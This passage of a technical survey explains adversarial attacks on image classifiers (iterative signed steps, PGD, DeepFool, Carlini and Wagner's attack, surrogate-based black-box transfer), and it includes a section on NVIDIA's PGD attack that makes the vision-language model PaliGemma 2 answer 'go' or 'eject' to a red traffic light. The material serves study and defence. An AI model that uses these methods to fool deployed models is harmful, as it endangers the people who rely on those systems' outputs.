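| 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.04 | B |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.96 | B |

After the second step, the gradient for the first pixel has changed sign, so the next step moves that pixel in the opposite direction. The lowest possible score is −1.05, reached with the first pixel darkened by 0.125.

On ImageNet, the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 more often than a single step did when ε was below 48. At larger values of ε it stopped improving, while the single step destroyed the content of the pictures. Kurakin and colleagues explain that small steps find finer perturbations, which leave the content intact. A targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, caused errors on most pictures even when ε was fairly small.

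### Projected gradient descent and the min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recognised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that this procedure is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to optimise a function under a constraint. Projection replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection is the clipping described above. For an L2 budget, it scales the whole perturbation down to length ε.

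Their version starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original picture. The attacker can also run it several times from different random points. These runs are called restarts, and the attack succeeds if any of them causes an error. "PGD" now refers to versions with or without the random start.

Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack because they saw attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

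minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, δ the perturbation, L the loss and E the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation trains the network on the worst version of each picture. If the true inner maximum is small enough for a picture, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. PGD finds a large loss but not necessarily the largest, so training against it doesn't provide this guarantee by itself.

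Lowering the inner maximum requires its gradient with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem lets one compute this by finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient of the loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and a deep network with ReLUs meets neither condition. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. The network also had to be large enough, because small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave the same answer to every picture when trained against PGD.

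### Do different starts lead to the same result?

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, so gradient steps on the inner problem may lead to a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained against PGD.

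However, the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line from one to another. So each picture had many different perturbations that were about equally harmful.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist, but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

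The evidence is about the size of the loss, though, and an evaluation counts errors. When a picture is close to the decision boundary, two runs can end with nearly equal losses and different labels. Their own test results show that restarts still matter. The networks below learned from PGD examples, and the budget is 0.3 for digits and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10:

| Pictures | Attack | Gradients per picture | Accuracy |
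|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| Digits | One signed step | 1 | 95.6% |
| Digits | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| Digits | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| Digits | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| Digits | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One signed step | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

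On digits, the error rate rises from 4.4% under one step to 10.7% under the strongest attack, so testing with a single step would have missed more than half of the errors. On CIFAR-10, twenty steps lower the network's accuracy by ten points more than one step does.

In the earlier ImageNet tests, the gap was much wider for ordinary networks, whose accuracy fell almost to zero under many-step attacks. Training against PGD tends to make the loss more linear, which probably explains why a one-step attack does comparatively well against the networks in the table.

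### Choosing the step size

An attack that takes n steps of size α cannot move a pixel further than nα. A common choice today is α = ε/4, the ratio Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 such steps with a random start and three restarts, and counts the worst result for each input. Twenty steps of ε/4 add up to 5ε, enough for a pixel to cross its allowed range of 2ε twice.

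PGD with very small steps can be weaker than the fast gradient sign method. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for classifiers of cybersecurity data. PGD with steps of 0.01 did less damage than one full-sized signed step, and it did more damage only when its steps were at least 0.05. The paper recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps. But with that setting, an attack that starts from the original input changes a feature by the full ε only if the sign of that feature's gradient stays the same at every step. If this holds for every feature, the attack ends at the same point as a single step of size ε.

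Steps that are too large cause the back-and-forth movement seen in the four-pixel example, where the first pixel alternates between −0.1 and −0.2 and never settles at −0.125. Doldo, Everett and colleagues found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that this often happens on real networks when the attack fails. The perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, then alternates between two points or goes round a longer loop. Each step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the attack as soon as a perturbation recurs, which cannot change the result.

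This saves much computation, because researchers recommend allowing at least 1,000 steps per picture but most successful attacks need only a few. Against an undefended ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the median was three steps of ε/4, so the network typically misclassified a picture before any pixel could change by the full ε. Even against networks trained to be robust, the median was two or three steps for pictures on which PGD succeeded. PGD spent the rest of the time on pictures where it never succeeded. Stopping at the first repeat cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of the five ImageNet models tested, but by less than 2% on two of the four CIFAR-100 models.

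Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, adapts the step size instead. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it begins with steps of 2ε to explore the allowed region, then checks its progress at set points. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation found so far. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. In the four-pixel example, halving the step twice, from 0.1 to 0.025, would bring the first pixel to exactly −0.125. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a newer attack, says Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size in advance.

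Auto-PGD is now a standard tool, but it doesn't always beat a fixed step. Doldo and colleagues compared the two on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, with up to 500 steps per picture. Fixed-step PGD left a lower accuracy on five of them, and on four the difference was between 7 and 11 points. Such large gaps are surprising for two attacks that climb the same loss. Doldo and colleagues ran the published Auto-PGD code without adjusting it to the models, so the cause may lie in how the code works on those models, not in adaptive steps themselves. For all but one of the ImageNet models, fixed-step PGD also came within one percentage point of the accuracies on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a set of attacks. The difference was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

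### DeepFool

Fixed-budget attacks climb the loss. A minimum-distance attack can head for the decision boundary instead. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the fact that the shortest path to the boundary of a linear classifier has an exact formula. They pretend that the network is linear, step to where the boundary would then be, recompute the gradient there and repeat until the label changes. With two classes and a score f whose sign gives the answer, each step is

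r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

For the plain four-pixel classifier, one such step gives the exact L2 solution, of length 0.171. The extra term makes the boundary curved, so the first step brings z from 0.8 to 0.34 instead of 0. The second step brings it to 0.02 and the third to 0.00003. The total perturbation has length 0.252, slightly more than the distance of 0.249 to the nearest point on the boundary.

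The example also shows two limitations. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to reach the other side. Each step is the shortest route from the current point, not from the original picture, so the steps can add up to more than the smallest possible perturbation. They call the method greedy and don't claim that it finds the minimum.

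With more than two classes, every wrong class k has its own linearised boundary at a distance of

|f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖₂

where f_k is that class's score and f_y is the score of the original class. DeepFool steps to the nearest of these boundaries. Under L∞, the step becomes a signed step whose size is |f_k − f_y| divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is close to the fast gradient sign method, except that the attacker calculates ε from the distance to the boundary instead of choosing it.

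In the original comparison, the size of a perturbation is its L2 length divided by the L2 length of the picture:

| Network and pictures | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 0.25 in over 4 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.024 in over 50 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 0.8 s | not tested | 0.047 in 0.08 s |

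DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is less fair, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all the pictures in a dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most pictures were changed more than necessary. They also measured the method's perturbations in L2, although its signed step is designed for L∞.

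### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty form of the smallest-change problem, but they replaced the loss with a more direct measure of success. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

where the Zs are the logits for the altered picture x + δ. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes, so the difference is the target's deficit. If κ is 0, the second term falls to zero as soon as the target class draws level, and there is no further reward for making the network more confident.

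For the four-pixel classifier with B as the target, the deficit is z. If c is below about 0.073, the best perturbation stops short of the boundary. For any larger c, it reaches exactly to the boundary, with the usual length of 0.171. When the penalty form uses cross-entropy, only one value of c leads exactly to the boundary, because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in B grows.

The choice of c is harder for a deep network, because a large c makes the first steps reduce the deficit as quickly as possible, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In their comparison of objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search per picture, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per round. The solution at the smallest successful c was within 5% of the best they found in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

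To keep the pixels between black and white, they replace each pixel with a new variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can change w freely. A mid-grey pixel corresponds to w = 0, and a pixel of 0.3 to w = −0.42. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so in practice they multiply tanh by slightly more than ½. They avoided clipping for two reasons. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. If the clipping is part of the objective, a pixel that has gone far past white has a gradient of zero and may stay stuck there.

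The constant κ sets the margin by which the attack must cross the decision boundary. With κ = 0.5, the four-pixel attack has to lower z to −0.5, which raises the length of the perturbation from 0.171 to 0.277 and the probability of class B from 0.50 to 0.62. A margin helps a perturbation keep working when conditions change, and κ = 0.05 is enough for the 20% brighter lighting in the earlier example. Carlini and Wagner use larger values of κ for examples meant to fool a second model as well.

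Carlini and Wagner's attack is best known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that leaves the loss with almost no usable gradient. The attack still depends on gradients throughout, but it takes them from the logits instead of the loss. Multiplying the four-pixel weights by 25 makes the gradient of the loss so small that it rounds to zero, while the gradient of the logit z becomes 25 times larger. Carlini and Wagner run the attack with Adam, an optimiser that follows gradients and adjusts the step for each variable. Plain gradient descent gave equally good results more slowly.

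### Seven ways to measure success

Carlini and Wagner chose this objective after testing seven candidates on 1,000 targeted attacks. The results below are for digits with a random target class and the tanh substitution:

| Objective | Average L2 size when successful | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Target's deficit in probability | 3.22 | 44% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.47 | 44% |
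| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 | 55% |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Target's deficit in logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 | 100% |

The formula for the fifth objective contains a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The second objective has the smallest average only because the average leaves out failed attempts, and it failed on more than half. Of the four objectives that always succeeded, the deficit in logits is the best and cross-entropy is the worst. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of all seven, but the other three failed about half the time or more.

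They attribute the differences to how evenly each objective balances against distance. The probability of an unlikely class hardly changes when the picture changes slightly, then rises steeply near the boundary. For the fourth objective, c had to be about a million on average before the attack would change the original picture at all, which is far too large once the probability starts to rise. Logits change almost in proportion to the distance travelled, so one value of c works throughout the attack. They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing because taking the logarithm offsets the flatness of a probability near zero.

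The tanh substitution, which keeps pixels in range, mattered much less. With the deficit in logits, clipping after each step gave an average perturbation size of 3.41, slightly better than 3.47 with tanh, while clipping inside the objective gave 4.11.

PGD is also less sensitive to the choice of objective. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with 30 steps of PGD using Carlini and Wagner's objective, accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps using cross-entropy. A signed step discards the scale of the gradient, and with a fixed budget the attack doesn't have to balance distance against success, so an uneven objective does little harm unless its gradient is zero.

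### How much smaller the perturbations became

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool on networks that were not trained to resist attacks. Because DeepFool is untargeted, they counted only the easiest target class for each picture. The average length of the perturbation fell from 2.11 with DeepFool to 1.36 with their attack on digits, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet.

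They also built attacks for the other two norms. L0 has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixel that contributes least and keeping it fixed from then on, until the L2 attack fails. On the four-pixel picture, this rules out changing the two lightly weighted pixels and then the second pixel, leaving the correct answer, which is to darken the first by 0.2. On digits, the attack changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 45 or more for the best earlier L0 attack.

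L∞ causes a different problem, because only the largest change affects the norm. An optimiser shrinks that one, another becomes the largest, and the search swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it. For random target classes, they compared the result with signed steps, searching for the smallest successful ε for each picture:

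| Pictures | Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | Repeated signed steps | One signed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.16 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (42%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.013 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| ImageNet | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The percentages are success rates. Almost all of the improvement over a single step comes from taking many steps, and the more elaborate objective adds little on the two smaller datasets. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a larger distortion (0.0092) than repeated signed steps did (0.0078), although they write that their attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones.

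They also claim that changing only the lowest bit of each colour value is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label, which is too strong for many targets. Changing that bit shifts a value by 1/255, or about 0.004, which is the average change they report for untargeted attacks. The average was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class. Unlike the panda of 2014, all their examples still work as ordinary 8-bit pictures. Their method rounds each colour value to the nearest level and, if this spoils an example, adjusts single pixels until it works again.

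The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

### Accuracy at a budget or distance to an error

The two families measure the same curve of accuracy against ε in different ways. PGD gives an upper bound on the accuracy at one value of ε. You can't tell from an accuracy of 45.8% at ε = 8/255 whether the misclassified pictures needed the full budget or much less, or how much larger the budget would have to be for the remaining pictures to fail.

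To plot a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, an attacker has to run PGD separately for each budget, but needs only one run of a minimum-distance attack. The plot requires the distance the attack finds for each picture, because an average such as 0.17 doesn't show how many pictures are misclassified at a given ε.

PGD is a good choice when the attacker's perturbation budget is known or when training examples must stay within a fixed limit. Comparing full curves across budgets is safer for ranking models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 30 robust models with many attacks and found that their ranking depends heavily on the budget, ε. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as ε varied, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Above the standard L∞ budget, however, they observed only one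 pair of models whose curves crossed.

To rank models without choosing an arbitrary budget ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each picture as the best real model for that picture. But this gives weight to large budgets that may not matter to a given user.

### Newer minimum-distance attacks

The seven attacks that Scionis and colleagues chose for their evaluation don't include DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack. The newer attacks avoid the slow search over c. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from 2021, takes projected gradient steps within a changing budget, which shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation so far if the current picture fools the network and grows if it doesn't. Others in the group are designed for particular norms, such as σ-zero for L0.

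Scionis and colleagues added a similar version of Auto-PGD, APGDmin. It estimates its first budget ε from the gradient, as the L∞ version of DeepFool does, and then adjusts it after every step. For the grey picture and the curved four-pixel classifier, the first L∞ estimate is 0.8/8 = 0.1. A signed step of that size leaves z at 0.16, so the budget has to grow towards the true minimum of 0.1375. Adjusting ε lets minimum-norm attacks use the same kind of projected step as fixed-budget attacks.

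No single attack was best on every picture, so they assembled combinations that take the smallest perturbation found by any member. They chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 pictures per model. The comparison was with AutoAttack. A combination limited to 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture equalled or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on

- all 13 models under L1
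- 12 of 13 under L2
- 10 of 13 under L∞

Under L2, a third as many passes gave the same count. The margins under L∞ were small, mostly a few tenths of a percentage point on a scale where 100% matches the best result from the pool of attacks. The comparison favours the new combinations in two ways. The pool that defines 100% consists of their own attacks, and AutoAttack is built for a single ε, so Scionis and colleagues had to estimate its curve by running it at ten budgets and drawing straight lines between the results.

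### A traffic light and a vision-language model

The same algorithms work on models that answer questions about pictures, because the attacker can treat each possible next word as a class. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes a picture and a text prompt. The picture showed a red traffic light, the prompt asked whether to stop or go, and the model answered "stop". The attacker could change the picture but not the prompt, and had full access to the model.

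NVIDIA used PGD to raise the logit for "go" relative to the logit for "stop", which is close to Carlini and Wagner's objective without the distance term. The attack took 20 steps:

| Step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

"Go" had overtaken "stop" by the eighth step, and most of the later change came from suppressing "stop". With a different target, the same method made the model answer "eject", which a developer expecting only two answers might not have planned for.

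This result comes from a single picture, and NVIDIA gives no perturbation budget for it, so it can't be compared with the error rates of image classifiers. The attack also required control over every pixel. When NVIDIA confined the changes to a white square, to imitate a sticker, the attack depended so much on exact placement and lighting that they considered it unlikely to work in the street. They recommend optimising over random movements and brightness changes, as Athalye and colleagues did for the 3D-printed turtle.

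## Attacks through a surrogate model

PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack all need gradients, but the gradients don't have to come from the model under attack. An attacker without access to the target's internals can compute adversarial examples on a surrogate, which is their own model for the same task, and send those examples to the target. The attack works if the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

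Suppose the target is the plain four-pixel classifier, with weights (4, −2, 1, −1), and the attacker's surrogate has weights (3, −1, −0.5, −1) and b = 0.3. The signs differ only for the third pixel, so a signed step computed on the surrogate moves that pixel the wrong way for the target. The target's score falls by (4 + 2 − 1 + 1)ε = 6ε instead of 8ε, and the attacker needs ε = 0.133 instead of 0.1. A wrong sign for the first pixel would have weakened the attack far more, because that pixel has half of the target's total absolute weight.

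Minimum-distance examples are a poor choice for attacks through a surrogate. The surrogate's score for the grey picture is 0.55, so a signed step of 0.1 exactly reaches the surrogate's decision boundary. After the same step, the target's score is 0.2 and its answer is still A. At ε = 0.15, the target's score is −0.1 and its answer is B.

### Early evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues gave the adversarial examples for each of their six digit classifiers to the other five. Success varied enormously:

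| Examples made on | Tested on | Average distortion | Error | Error under noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, medium weight decay | Linear, weak weight decay | 0.10 | 87.1% | 5.0% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | Two layers of 100 units | 0.14 | 48.1% | 0% |
| Two layers of 200 units | Two layers of 100 units | 0.065 | 20.3% | 0% |
| Linear, weak weight decay | Two layers of 100 units | 0.062 | 2% | 0% |
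| Two layers of 100 units | Autoencoder features | 0.058 | 2% | 0.8% |

Part of this variation comes from the size of the perturbations. Each set of examples was only as distorted as its source model required, so examples from the classifiers that were hardest to fool were more distorted and more likely to fool other models. Examples from the three linear classifiers, in order of increasing distortion, fooled the 100-unit network 2%, 35.9% and 48.1% of the time.

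In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made on the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused 2.7% errors. The direction of the original perturbations had transferred to the second network, but the perturbations were too small to fool it often.

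### Why models make the same mistake

Different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this with digits that a maxout network misclassified after a signed step. A linear softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of them, and a shallow RBF network did so for 16.0%. These figures are low partly because the second model sometimes classified the digit correctly. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier's label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network's label matched it 54.3% of the time.

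Their explanation builds on the linear account of adversarial examples. They suggest that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different parts of the data, so the direction that fools one network also fools the others into predicting the same wrong class.

The softmax result fits this hypothesis, but it has no baseline. Agreement by chance would be about 11% if errors fell evenly on the nine wrong digits, and higher if most models favour a few digits when they fail. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component, since it agrees with the softmax classifier at nearly the same rate (53.6%). But all three models may instead have learned the same fragile patterns from the same digits, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict. Goodfellow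 and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker may have neither the target's training data nor anything like it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the target can supply the labels. Their attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
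2. Choose a type of model that suits the task. For pictures, a convolutional network is a reasonable guess.
3. Send every input in the set to the target and record the label.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled set.
5. For each input x, add a new one, x + λ · sign(∂F/∂x), where F is the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave to x.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then apply the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and send the results to the target.

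The derivatives in step 5 form one row of the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input value. The attacker uses them to query the target where the surrogate's output is changing. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

A positive λ raises the surrogate's output for the label it already assigns, which tends to move the picture away from the decision boundary. For the grey picture and the surrogate above, λ = 0.1 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which both models label A with more confidence than before. A λ of −0.1 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), where the surrogate's score is exactly 0 but the target still assigns the label A. This second label is more useful to the attacker because it shows that the surrogate's boundary is in the wrong place. This may be one reason why surrogates improved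 when Papernot and colleagues made λ alternate between positive and negative. After nine rounds, the share of test digits that a surrogate network labelled the same way as a target network rose from 78% to 89%. Papernot and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past black or white.

The researchers first attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for them. They never saw its design or weights. At ε = 0.3, examples made with a surrogate that started from 150 digits in a standard test set fooled the target 84.24% of the time. The rate was 78.72% for a surrogate that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The surrogate's training set doubles in every round, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 6,400 labelled inputs, the only query count the paper gives for MetaMind.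 By the same rule, the 150 seeds behind the 84.24% result become 9,600 inputs.

For classifiers trained by Amazon and Google on the same digits, the paper gives both numbers. The percentages are the shares of 10,000 altered digits that the target misclassified at ε = 0.3:

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
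|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The rates people usually quote, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, are for logistic regression surrogates trained with 800 queries. In the row for 2,000 queries, λ alternates and the set stops doubling after three rounds. The attacker then extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round, for a total of 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

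Papernot and colleagues attacked models in their own accounts, trained on digits they had uploaded, rather than products in use. Both models were about 92% accurate on clean digits. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which explains why a logistic regression surrogate did so well after 800 queries. A step of 0.3 is easy to see on a digit, although people can still read the digit.

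The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate. The two used against MetaMind classified only 81% and 67% of clean test digits correctly. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%. The surrogate's design matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. At ε = 0.4, transfer rates for nine designs ranged from 43% to 76%, and the three without convolutional layers had the lowest rates.

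They also compared the signs of the two models' gradients on 10,000 digits. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent, and the signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the ink is. This matches the four-pixel example, in which agreement matters most for heavily weighted pixels. But the test statistic predicts transfer poorly, since it was lowest for the surrogate whose adversarial examples transferred best.

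### Targets without gradients

Only the surrogate has to be differentiable. The one-question tree, which outputs A if the first pixel is brighter than 0.4 and B otherwise, has no useful gradient. But an attacker can query it with varied pictures and train a logistic regression on the results. The regression's output changes gradually from B to A, so it has a gradient, and its largest weight will be a positive one on the first pixel. A signed step of 0.15 based on this gradient darkens that pixel from 0.5 to 0.35, and the tree then outputs B.

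The signed step also suits larger trees. A tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold, and the step moves every value by the full ε. The surrogate therefore only has to give the right sign for the values that the tree tests, not the thresholds' locations, as long as the thresholds are within ε of those values.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured transfer between five kinds of digit classifier. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying 87.42% of the examples made on a logistic regression and at least 47.20% of those from any source. The deep network was the hardest, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. The lowest rate was for examples made on the tree, and may be due to their smaller perturbations, which had only about a tenth of the total change of the others. An ensemble in which all five models voted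 still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

These source models were all trained on correctly labelled digits. Copying a tree through queries is harder. In the query experiments, a surrogate network gave the same label as a target tree on at most 63% of test digits, compared with at least 77% for the other kinds of target.

### When a stronger attack transfers worse

Earlier papers on transfer used different models, pictures and settings, so their success rates were hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran more than a hundred attacks under common conditions. Each attack altered the same 1,000 pictures by at most 16/255 per colour value, and untargeted iterative attacks took ten steps. The surrogate was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the targets were three other convolutional networks,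 four vision transformers (which process a picture as a set of patches) and five defences.

In the benchmark, one signed step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the pictures, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%. Surprisingly, the ten steps did worse than the single step against VGG-16, an older convolutional network whose gradients the attacker never used. They succeeded on only 36.5% of the pictures, compared with 54.6% for the single step.

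The same pattern appears when the curved four-pixel classifier is the surrogate and the plain one is the target. With ε = 0.4, a single step fails on the surrogate, while six steps of 0.1 succeed because they avoid darkening the first pixel too far. But darkening that pixel further always lowers the plain target's score, so the single step lowers it to −2.4 and the six steps only to −1.6. If the target's b were 1.8 higher, the single step would still change its answer, but the six steps would not.

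Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the surrogate. Each new gradient fits the perturbation more closely to that network, including details that no other network shares. A single step relies on the overall slope, more of which the models share.

Extra steps are still useful if something keeps the attack from following those details. Most newer methods do this in one of three ways.

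### Momentum, transformations and several surrogates

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓJ(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

The constant μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. Dividing each step's gradient by its L1 norm puts all the steps on the same scale, so one large gradient can't dominate the sum. Directions that persist from step to step build up in g, and those that keep reversing cancel out. Later methods also average gradients from points around the current picture, or look for broad regions of high loss instead of narrow peaks, because a small difference between surrogate and target is less likely to leave the picture outside a broad region.

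Input-transformation attacks alter the picture before computing each gradient. The Diverse Inputs Method randomly resizes it and pads it back to a fixed size. Other methods shift it, rotate blocks of it or mix in some of another picture. The perturbation has to work on all these versions, just as the 3D-printed turtle's had to work from many viewpoints. Here the variation stands in for differences between models.

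Attacking several surrogates at once is the most direct approach. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, introduced it for large networks and used it to fool the commercial image classifier Clarifai.com. For a wrong label l, the 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* gives an objective that amounts to

minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(l | x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

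where pᵢ is surrogate i's probability for the label and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. An example that fools several models is more likely to fool another, as *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) explains. Suppose the four-pixel attacker adds a second surrogate, with weights (3, −2, 1.5, 0.5). It has the wrong sign for the fourth pixel, as the first has for the third. The sum of the two is (6, −3, 1, −0.5), and all four signs are now correct.

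Wang and colleagues' results show how much each idea adds. All the figures are success rates, and the last column is the average for the four transformers:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Ten signed steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 12.3% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and Diverse Inputs | 98.7% | 71.0% | 40.5% |
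| Momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% | 100% (a surrogate) | 54.4% |
| MEF, which looks for broad regions | 99.3% | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| OPS, which combines many transformations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 94.8% |

All the iterative attacks are almost perfect on ResNet-50 itself, so success on the surrogate says nothing about which will transfer.

The attacker can also improve the surrogate. An attack called DRA fine-tunes it so that its gradients follow how the data vary from class to class. Examples from the tuned ResNet-50 fooled the transformers 82% of the time on average. Against a network trained to resist attacks, they succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 60.9% for examples from OPS.

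How well an attack transfers depends on more than the similarity between the models. When the surrogate was a transformer, several attacks fooled VGG-16 more often than the other transformers, so VGG-16 must be easier to fool in general.

### How far to trust the comparison

Some claims were weak when the attacks were tested under the same conditions. Variance tuning, a 2021 attack that averages gradients from nearby points, beat several later methods that use gradients in similar ways, one of which did worse on average than plain momentum. Wang and colleagues blame the weak baselines used in earlier papers.

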